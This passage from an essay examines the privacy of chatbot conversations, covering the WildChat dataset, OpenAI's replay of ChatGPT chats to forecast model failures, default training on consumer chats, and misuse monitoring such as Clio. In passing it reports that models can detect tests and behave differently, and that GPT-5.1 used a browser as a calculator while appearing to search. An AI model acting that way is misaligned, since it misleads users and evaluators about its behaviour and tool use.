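A user who regrets agreeing would find it hard to withdraw. Since the service had no accounts, people can't easily prove that a conversation is theirs. Even if the team removed it, older copies would survive. The University of Massachusetts, for example, keeps one on a research computing cluster. According to UMass Unity's *Wildchat*, it came from a third party's re-upload in July 2024. The licence for the newest version of WildChat lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose if they credit the source, so people who copy it don't have to tell the team. With public datasets, a chance to delete before publication, as in ShareLM,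 is much more useful to users than a right to delete afterwards.

### Why developers want real conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will lie, give dangerous advice or mishandle someone in distress. Developers usually test it on prompts that people or other models have invented, or on real prompts that caused trouble before. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain why these tests are not enough. Testers can't think of every situation. They also choose prompts likely to cause failures, so the results don't show how common those failures will be in ordinary use.

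Models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified about 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of real conversations replayed for testing.

Real conversations also contain failures that users don't complain about. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 annotate 100,000 WildChat conversations. Claude found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. These percentages are uncertain because a model assigned the labels, but a company that waited for complaints would miss many failures. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the prompts to more recent models, failures were much rarer but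 still mostly invisible.

### How OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI described its method in December 2025 and published a full account in June 2026. Its researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The researchers use the proportion of bad answers to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast against real traffic.

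The forecasts were useful but uneven. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, while forecasts based on OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts were right in seven. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, a behavior called "calculator hacking". But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

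The method can only find failures common enough to turn up in the sample. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A failure that occurs three times in 100,000 conversations therefore requires a sample of about 100,000, and one that occurs once in ten million requires about 30 million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the company can find more failures by using more computing power instead of more manual work. But it would also have to use more people's conversations.

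OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Before the analysis, software removed account details and other identifying information. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, and Temporary Chats, which are for conversations users don't want kept in their history. They published only aggregate results.

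Users had some notice, but not much. On ordinary accounts they have to opt out, and someone who reads that their data may "improve the model" won't necessarily picture an unreleased model answering their old messages. Still, those words can fairly be read to include testing. Testing is also milder than training in one respect, because a model doesn't learn from test prompts and so can't repeat them to other users. If OpenAI's software removes identifiers about as well as the tools used on WildChat, some will remain, but far fewer people will be able to see them than in WildChat.

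In related work, OpenAI has been less careful to publish only aggregates. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to search stored conversations for users whose mood was getting worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The paper includes paraphrased examples. In one, a user wanted help making a girl they liked cry. In another, a user who seemed distressed wanted help rewriting a message asking someone for a gift card.

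These examples name nobody, and because they are paraphrased, a phrase search won't find the original conversations. But the users might recognise themselves, and they had confided in an assistant without expecting to appear on a research blog. Invented examples based on several conversations would have explained the failures just as well.

Microsoft took similar precautions with the Copilot data that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, though they wanted to understand users' habits rather than test a new model. Software removed identifying details first, the data stayed in secure systems, and every published figure covered more than 200 users. They could not release the Copilot data, so they repeated their analysis on WildChat to let outsiders examine the method.

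### Difficult cases and safety filters

Developers also pick out conversations that models handled badly and use them as a permanent test. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.4 documentation that it built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal answers. It warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. Sheahan's test of the models that judged conversations likewise combined ChatGPT traffic with red-teaming.

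Logs are also useful for training safety classifiers, the models that label messages as harmful or harmless. Developers collect requests, have people or other models label them, and train the classifier on the results. Logs show how people actually phrase attempts at misuse. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic tools flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. Zhao and colleagues also found that many attempts to get around a model's restrictions were exact copies of texts circulating online, which a red-teamer working alone might never have written. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) cites WildGuard, a set of moderation tools, among the projects that have drawn on WildChat.

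A collection of difficult cases is likely to contain a higher proportion of very private conversations than a random sample. OpenAI's categories, for example, include self-harm, abuse and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Unlike professional red-teamers, people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis don't expect their messages to be used to test models. Developers could rewrite these conversations with invented details, but they would have to check that the new versions still caused the same failures.

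### Could volunteers' conversations be enough?

Williams and colleagues found that forecasts of failure rates based on recent ChatGPT traffic were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, and those based on WildChat by a factor of 2.44. If a failure occurs ten times in 100,000 answers, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 6 or 18 with private traffic and about 4 or 24 with WildChat. WildChat's forecasts are noticeably less accurate, which gives OpenAI a reason to test models on its customers' conversations, but they are surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations that are two or three years old.

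It does much worse on behaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about finished work. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. However, OpenAI has sources of data besides its customers. Williams and colleagues simulated the company's coding agents using about 120,000 records of work by its own employees.

A better argument for testing on private traffic is that volunteers are not typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents heavy, skilled users, and Sheahan and Carroll expected people who share their chats voluntarily to leave out sensitive matters. Asking for explicit consent could therefore exclude the conversations that would reveal a model's most serious failures. For example, a developer that tested only on volunteers' conversations might never learn how its model responds to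 someone who is thinking about suicide and would never donate the chat.

OpenAI's existing method has a smaller version of the same gap, because it excludes users who have opted out. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against traffic with the same exclusions, so the results don't show how well the forecasts apply to those users.

One advantage of WildChat is that outsiders can use it. AI companies can't exchange their users' conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll could give 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and compare the answers. They used an OpenAI model as the judge, which may have biased the ranking towards OpenAI's models. Anyone who doubts the ranking can repeat the comparison with another judge, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT traffic.

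### Weighing the two sources

| Parameter | WildChat | OpenAI's replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The user and anyone the user mentioned | The same |
| Sender | The user, then the research team | The user, then the part of OpenAI that runs ChatGPT |
| Recipient | Anyone | OpenAI's researchers and models |
| Information type | Conversations with many identifiers removed, a rough location and a code that links them | De-identified conversations, new answers and grades |
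| Transmission principle | Explicit agreement to publication | A general permission to improve models, given by not opting out |

Publishing what WildChat's users wrote about themselves passes the first stage, because the service had told them it would publish their conversations and there was no earlier promise of confidentiality to break. Publishing the immigration firm's clients' information was a clear breach, because it had been shared in a confidential relationship and ended up on a searchable website.

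In the second stage, WildChat's value to safety research is a strong point in its favor. Without it, outsiders would have far less evidence to check what AI companies say about their models. But very little of that value depends on revealing a firm's clients or letting every visitor link one person's conversations. The team could keep most of the benefit by removing the hashes from the public version, running better detectors over the text, and limiting access to conversations about identifiable third parties to vetted researchers.

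OpenAI's tests are harder to classify in the first stage, because no settled norm covers replaying old conversations to new models. The information stays with the company the user gave it to, but the company is using it for a new purpose. The British users who were relaxed about a provider training its own models on their chats would probably be at least as relaxed about testing, though nobody asked them about it.

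The second stage favours OpenAI fairly strongly. A fault the company misses can affect hundreds of millions of people, some of them in danger, and the users whose conversations it replays are among those who benefit from testing. People talk to an assistant to get good answers, so testing supports the purpose of the conversation in a way that advertising would not. The harm to each user is small as long as the conversations stay inside the company and it releases only totals. OpenAI should still tell users in plain words that it tests new models on their chats, which would take almost no effort. The case is weaker for published paraphrases and for permanent collections of people's worst moments, because both expose individuals more than a forecast requires.

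The difference is easiest to see for the mother of the woman with the numb hand, who never used a chatbot herself. If her daughter had described her symptoms to WildChat, the mother's multiple sclerosis would be in a public dataset, possibly next to everything else her daughter had asked. In OpenAI's test, a grading model would process the same sentence, and the result would be counted in a percentage.

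## Training on consumer conversations unless the user opts out

Most large providers train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, even though developers have no reliable way to remove one person's messages from a model after training. By contrast, when OpenAI replays a conversation to test a new model, the model doesn't learn from it.

A provider can defend training on these conversations by saying that the user accepted terms of service that allow it. It can't appeal to public availability, because the conversations were never public. But the terms-of-service defence has much the same weakness as the public-availability argument, because it treats a limited permission as a broader one. A woman who accepts the terms so that she can ask about her numb hand has not obviously agreed to let the provider train on her conversation.

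### How a conversation becomes training data

Providers describe the process only in outline, but it has roughly five steps:

1. The provider stores the conversation, usually so that the user can return to it.
2. Its software checks whether the conversation is eligible. It normally leaves out business accounts, people who have switched training off, and temporary chats.
3. The software cuts the link to the user's account and may filter out sensitive details. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company does both.
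4. The developer selects material. Providers disclose least about this step, though Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess the answers and suggest better ones.
5. The developer trains a model on the result.

In one common form of training, the developer takes a conversation *x* and a good answer made up of word fragments *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights and written θ, to reduce

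L(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

This quantity falls as the model gives the good answer a higher probability. The developer adjusts the model's weights slightly for each batch of examples and repeats this many times. Every example changes the same weights, so nobody can later find and delete the part that came from one person.

Developers often score only the answer during training, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the user's message. But a helpful answer tends to mention facts from that message. In the symptoms case, it might well begin by noting that the user's mother has multiple sclerosis.

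Training can also take other forms, such as teaching a model to prefer answers that people rated highly. Providers often use the phrase "improve the model" for all of these, and sometimes for building safety filters or fixing faults in the product. A user who sees a single switch with that label can't tell which of these uses it controls.

### What six companies' policies allow

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened new accounts to see which other documents a user would encounter. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law.

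King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker than for the others. They found no mention of AI training in Amazon's policies, so they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their table lists Amazon's default as "not specified".

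Privacy policies show what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. OpenAI, however, explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it does improve ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, unless they opt out.

King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Elsewhere, though, they write that all six companies seem to keep some chats without a time limit, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Long storage matters even if a company never trains on a chat, because hackers can steal it and courts or governments can demand it.

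Companies' practices on children varied widely. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not verify their ages. Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on the chats of teenagers who opted in. King and colleagues found no separate rule for teenagers at Amazon, Meta or OpenAI and inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. The inference is reasonable, but the lack of a stated rule is weak evidence. OpenAI now lets parents control the training setting on a teenager's account, but only if the family has linked the accounts.

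Even specialists found the documents hard to follow. King and colleagues had to read six for OpenAI alone, and important details often appeared only in help pages, so a user who carefully read the main privacy policy could still have missed them.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic used to be an exception. It promised in its *Privacy Policy* (2024) not to train its models on users' messages or Claude's answers unless its systems flagged the conversation for a safety review, the user reported it (for instance, through the feedback buttons), or the user explicitly opted in.

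Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August that the company would train on new conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it to. Anthropic said that more data would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

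Existing users had to choose in a pop-up window. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the deadline as 28 September, but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October. After that date, users could not continue using Claude until they had chosen.

Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* describes a big blue "Accept" button that opted users in by default and a smaller switch for opting out. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explains that users who wanted to refuse had to turn the switch off and then press "Accept". Pressing "Accept" could therefore mean either agreeing to training or refusing it, depending on a switch that the user might not have noticed.

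Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) calls this a "quiet change", which seems unfair. Anthropic announced it publicly and emailed its users, and nobody could keep using Claude for long without seeing the window, though Anthropic was at fault for how it asked the question.

Anthropic would also keep the conversations for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. It said the longer period would support model development and safety work. Users could not allow training and also choose a shorter storage period. They could instead delete conversations by hand, since Anthropic promised not to use deleted ones in future training.

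Anthropic did not apply the change to old conversations unless the user resumed them. This protection was important because people had written those messages under the earlier promise. But the data Anthropic may use includes the entire conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. If a man told Claude about his divorce in 2024 and returned to the same conversation in late 2025, with the switch on, to ask one more question, everything he had written in 2024 could become training data.

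The arrangement still applied in 2026. Anthropic wrote in the July entry of its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that users could control whether it used their conversations to improve its models.

### What an opt-out leaves out

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor, collected privacy policies, help pages and screenshots of the settings between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study covers what companies tell users and does not audit their internal practices. Where the documents were unclear, Christakis recorded that as a finding instead of guessing.

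The table combines these findings with information from the companies' own pages. The entries for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are current as of late 2026, and those for Grok and DeepSeek are current as of February.

| Assistant | How to stop training | What the user loses | What the provider may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A switch in the data settings | Nothing stated, and chat history stays | Conversations in which the user rates an answer |
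| Claude | A switch in the privacy settings | Nothing stated | Rated conversations, and flagged ones for safety work |
| Gemini | Turning off "Keep activity" | Saved chat history | The last 24 hours of chats if the user sends feedback |
| Grok | One setting on X and another on grok.com | Nothing stated | Rated conversations |
| DeepSeek | The policy mentions a right to opt out but gives no clear route | Unclear | Unclear |

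A user who has opted out of training may still release a whole conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. Christakis identified OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, as companies that make this exception, and Anthropic and Google have similar ones. Christakis calls this a silent override, but it is not always silent, because ChatGPT's feedback form includes a notice that OpenAI may train on the current chat.

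Even with a notice, the exception lets a developer collect more than it needs. To learn why an answer was bad, the developer needs that answer and enough of the conversation to make sense of it, which may be only a message or two. Under data minimisation, the developer would start with that part and ask before taking the rest.

If Gemini users turn off "Keep activity", Google keeps their new chats for only 72 hours, so they can't return to a conversation about a work project or an illness the following week. Users who need the history have to leave the setting on and accept that Google may train on their chats. ChatGPT lets users keep their history and opt out of training, so the trade-off is a design choice. Christakis recommends that every provider separate chat history, storage time and training.

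A person can also opt out of training in one product and overlook the setting in another. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full environments its coding assistant Codex works in, including files and tools. Google warns that changing Gemini's settings doesn't change those of its other services.

### Photos and files uploaded through Google Search

Android Authority (2026) reported in late May that Google was introducing a "Save Media" setting for images and recordings that people submit through Search. According to Min's *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* (2026), the change covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, but not Google Photos. Google can save uploaded images, files, audio and video, and use people's saved history to train generative AI models. Training on these uploads is the default, according to Axios' *What happens to the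 secrets you share with AI*. Users can turn off "Save Media" alone or their whole search history.

Google says in *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* that it disconnects data from the user's account before training on it. It also promises to ask permission before showing anyone's uploaded media to human reviewers for model improvement. Google can therefore ask users directly when it thinks the matter is sensitive enough, but it doesn't ask them before training on their data.

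Contextual integrity is a clearer objection to this change than to training on chats. Prégent's argument that new technologies have no settled norms is weaker here, because people have used search engines and translation tools for decades. Someone who photographs a hospital letter to translate it expects the photo to be used for that purpose. The letter may also name a doctor or a relative, who will never see Google's settings.

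### Whether the switch reaches earlier conversations

Opting out mostly affects future training. Anthropic says in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that after a user opts out, it will stop using their stored chats in new training runs, but the chats will remain in training that has already started and in finished models. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, and its page doesn't mention those it has already stored. A cautious ChatGPT user would therefore opt out before the first sensitive conversation.

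Deleting old chats doesn't fully solve this either. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Separating a chat from its account protects the user from readers who want to identify them, but it also means the user can no longer ask for the chat to be removed, much like WildChat's users, who had no accounts.

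The risk that a model will repeat someone's chat to a stranger is probably small. A private conversation usually appears only once in training data, and an attacker would rarely know how it began. Christakis found few documented cases of mainstream chatbots exposing identifiable private chats in this way. Christakis also cites research from Stanford and Yale in which Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, but the researchers could prompt the model with the book's own words, and popular books presumably appear many times in training data.

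Christakis also asked the five assistants whether they might leak an academic's unpublished ideas. They all called the risk very low or negligible but still recommended precautions, such as opting out or leaving out the most original parts. This is poor evidence about training, since chatbots often invent details about their makers, but the answers do show that a user who asks about the risk will get a confusing reply.

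### Why businesses get the opposite default

OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's 2025 policy change also excluded its commercial services. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying customers have privacy by default and ordinary consumers must opt out to get it.

The training default depends on the type of contract, so consumers who pay still get the consumer default. Anthropic's change applied to its paid Pro and Max subscriptions, and Christakis found that ChatGPT's default was the same on every consumer plan, free or paid. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, by contrast, the business customer is the data controller, the party that decides what happens to personal data, and Anthropic handles the data on its behalf.

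The providers don't explain in these documents why the defaults differ, but the most likely reason is bargaining power. A company has trade secrets, legal duties to its own customers, and lawyers who read contracts, and it could take a large order elsewhere. An individual subscriber who dislikes the terms can only leave, and the main competitors have similar terms.

Business accounts contain other people's confidential information, which is a good reason for providers to exclude them from training by default, but consumer chats contain such information too. OpenAI excludes its ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces by default. If a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and family history there, OpenAI won't train on them unless the organisation agrees, but it may train on the same facts if the patient types them into ChatGPT at home and hasn't opted out. This difference would make no sense to the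 patient's mother, whose illness is part of that history.

### Notice, consent and a switch that is already on

Nissenbaum counts notice and consent as separate transmission principles. Information may flow under notice once the person has been told, but under consent only if the person agrees. An opt-out is notice with a right to object, and the provider treats silence as agreement.

Leaving the training setting on is evidence of agreement only if users know they can turn it off. Few of the British users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed knew they could opt out, so the rest can't have decided to leave it on. King and colleagues add that most people keep default settings anyway, especially when the setting controls something they can't see. They also criticise OpenAI's label for the switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusal look selfish without describing what the company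 does with the data.

Anthropic's pop-up is harder to classify. Min calls it an opt-in request, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both are partly right. Anthropic made every existing user face the choice, which is much better than a setting that most people never open. But pressing "Accept" also meant accepting the new terms, which people had to do to keep using Claude, so we can't tell from the record whether someone was glad to share their conversations or only wanted to get back to work.

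Anthropic could have told them apart by asking about training separately, with two equally prominent buttons and no answer preselected. Agreeing would then have been consent in the ordinary sense, at least for what users say about themselves. The people they mention, such as the mother, still would not have given permission.

### The providers' case

Providers reasonably argue that conversations improve their models. Microsoft, for example, argues that more diverse conversations help its assistant understand regional languages and cultural references, which should benefit people underrepresented in other training data. Anthropic's point about safety is plausible too. Its earlier policy already let it learn from conversations its systems had flagged, but those don't include the misuse the systems missed.

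Defenders can also argue that training on chats is a fair return for a free or cheap service. WildChat offered users a similar exchange, but stated the terms plainly before they began. The argument would be stronger if paying subscribers were opted out by default. Anthropic offered a free version of Claude for years without training on most of its users' chats. Such a service was therefore possible, though Anthropic might not have been able to sustain it as competitors used more data.

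The last defence of training by default is that anyone who objects can opt out. This is largely true of ChatGPT and Claude, where users have fairly good control over ordinary training if they turn the setting off early and never rate an answer. But most people don't know the setting exists, so that is a lot to expect of them.

### Applying the theory

A user sends her conversation to an assistant to get an answer. The provider then passes a de-identified copy to the people and systems that build its next model. The data subjects and the company are the same in both flows, but in the second the information helps shape a product for everyone. The transmission principle changes most, because she gave the information to get help, while the provider reuses it on the grounds that she did not object.

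For most chatbots, the first stage of the test gives no firm answer because users and providers have not settled on a norm. Claude is an exception because Anthropic had published one. Anthropic made users choose before replacing that norm for new conversations, which departed from the norm without betraying it. Training on messages from 2024 because a user reopened an old chat comes much closer to a betrayal, unless the user clearly understood that this would happen.

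In the second stage, the benefits matter a good deal because better answers serve the purpose for which people use an assistant. The harm to any one person is usually small. Public opinion may depend on the kind of information. Most of the British users whom Malki and colleagues surveyed were relaxed about a provider training on their chats in general, but in the Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, fewer than 29% of American adults accepted training on health information. The case for training would be weaker if the provider also used the conversations to sell things. Axios reports that Meta uses interactions with its assistant to personalise advertising, but excludes some sensitive topics such as health.

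These benefits justify asking people for their conversations, but not treating a failure to opt out as consent. King and colleagues put the number of ChatGPT users at 700 million in August 2025. If one in twenty had agreed to a plain request, OpenAI would have had conversations from 35 million people. Those volunteers would not have been typical, but the company could still have used other users' conversations in tests to find failures, which doesn't put the conversations into a model's weights.

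Training on consumer chats can be acceptable, but the current opt-out default doesn't adequately show that users have accepted it. Asking users a neutral question at sign-up would solve most of the problem for their own information. Providers would also need to stop treating a rating as permission to use the whole conversation, and Google would need to let people keep their chat history without agreeing to training.

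## Monitoring conversations for misuse and for usage statistics

A provider can still analyse a user's conversations after the user switches off training. It runs software over chats to catch people who misuse the assistant and to learn what people use it for. Privacy policies often group these purposes under broad terms such as safety or service improvement, but they require different information. A provider has to know which account wrote the messages to stop someone who is planning an attack, but it can count how many people ask for help with websites without identifying them.

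Opting out of training normally doesn't stop a provider from monitoring conversations for misuse or compiling usage statistics from them. Christakis found that most providers reserve the right to use conversations for security and safety after a user opts out, for instance to investigate abuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) analysed a million conversations with Claude when Anthropic did not yet train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic relied instead on a part of its privacy policy that allowed it to study aggregated and anonymised use.

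Christakis recommends separate controls for training, analytics and safety. Letting users opt out of misuse detection would defeat its purpose, since the people a provider most needs to catch would be the first to opt out. That reason for refusing an opt-out does not apply to usage statistics.

### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can reach the police:

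1. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, look for signs of misuse.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a violation or passes it on. OpenAI may close the account and any others the person has, and the person can appeal.
4. Investigators examine a small number of serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones.
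5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Human reviewers are needed because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose that one in a million of a billion users is planning violence, and that a classifier catches 90% of these 1,000 people but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. The share of flagged people who are dangerous is then

900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%.

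If reviewers mistakenly reported only 1% of the harmless cases, the police would still hear about 1,000 innocent people, more than the number of dangerous users the classifier caught. These figures are invented, but any company searching for very rare behaviour among so many people faces the same problem.

OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about mental health. The company said that it might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not reporting self-harm because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn that OpenAI scanned chats and might call the police.

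OpenAI has since preferred to alert other recipients when a user is in distress. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but it shares only what the parent needs to help and doesn't hand over the conversation. In April 2026 it also planned to let adults name a trusted contact. Both arrangements limit who receives information and what type they receive, which is the kind of adjustment Nissenbaum recommends.

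### Who reads flagged chats and how long they last

All five providers that Christakis studied reserve the right to let people read consumers' conversations. Only Google plainly warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users generally can't find out whether someone has read a particular chat. Christakis recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to human review, or give them a log of who has had access.

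When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag messages and answers, the company keeps them for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Christakis found no separate storage period for reviewed chats at OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek, so their users can't tell how long these companies will keep such chats.

The long storage matters partly because many flags are mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, apparently because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If a classifier wrongly flags a CV today, the applicant's employment history could stay in Anthropic's safety records for two years.

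Keeping data for two years may be reasonable for investigating someone who returns under new accounts, but seven years is harder to justify. Christakis explains that the scores help Anthropic see whether a classifier is triggered more or less often over time, but monthly totals seem sufficient for that.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The company contacted the police only after the shooting.

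Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some employees at the company wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but that leaders decided the posts did not meet the threshold of an imminent risk of serious harm.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, defended that decision, writing that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. O'Leary said the company had since loosened its criteria so that it could report someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that she had used a second account, which its systems for catching banned users had missed.

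The classifier had found the account and a person had reviewed it, so the disagreement is about what should have happened next. An earlier report might have saved lives, but nobody can know whether the police would have had grounds to act eight months before the attack, or whether their intervention would have prevented it.

People were angry at OpenAI in 2025 for reporting too much, and in 2026 for reporting too little. In July, AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia was preparing to sue OpenAI and that families had already sued in California. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report* (2026).

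The Canadian government's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting crises, as Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* explains. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that companies will treat this as encouragement to send sensitive chats to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to read them.

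As the article describes it, the bill asks companies to disclose their criteria "if any exist" but doesn't require them to report anyone. The worry is still plausible, though. A company that fails to report a killer may face lawsuits from a whole town, while someone it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came, so companies will probably err towards reporting. Published criteria would at least let outsiders see if that happens.

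### How Clio counts conversations

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is a system for finding patterns in conversations without having people read them. It works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simple facts such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, *v*, so that similar answers get similar numbers. Clio then sorts them into groups by a standard method called k-means, which looks for groups with a small total squared distance between each answer and the centre of its group: Σᵢ ‖*v*ᵢ − μ_g(i)‖², where μ_g(i) is the centre of answer *i*'s group.
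3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary reveals private information. This includes information about small groups, such as a business with 15 employees.

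Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Reading everyone's chats used to be impractical, but cost now does little to prevent it.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio reconstructed the mix of 20 broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The test doesn't show that Clio is equally good at subtler judgements, such as whether a user is upset.

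In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. This is encouraging, but the test didn't cover many groups. If each group had about 100 conversations, there would be 50 groups, and finding no leaks among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of groups containing private information.

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT also used automated classifiers to sort messages into categories, so the researchers could work with the results without seeing the messages. A fixed label such as "health" can hardly reveal a private detail, but a description that a model writes freely might. Clio relies on such descriptions, despite the greater risk, to find uses that nobody thought to list.

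### What Anthropic has done with Clio

The first large study found that building web and mobile apps accounted for over 10% of Claude conversations. Chinese and Japanese conversations were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly.

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch misuse. In safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can see the results and trace them back to individual accounts. They found, for example, a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that looked at one chat at a time would have missed it.

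In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic tells users that employees get no access to raw conversations and that the system never analyses a specific person's behaviour. This is accurate for usage research, but a user who knew only this would be surprised by the safety investigations.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that over half of the conversations in the Stanford study involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The teams received only group-level descriptions and counts, which Anthropic has also published.

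Privacy protections prevented anyone from reading the conversations to check Claude's labels, so mistakes were hard to notice. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. It also warned the teams that Claude's descriptions sometimes exaggerate safety problems.

### A disputed privacy audit

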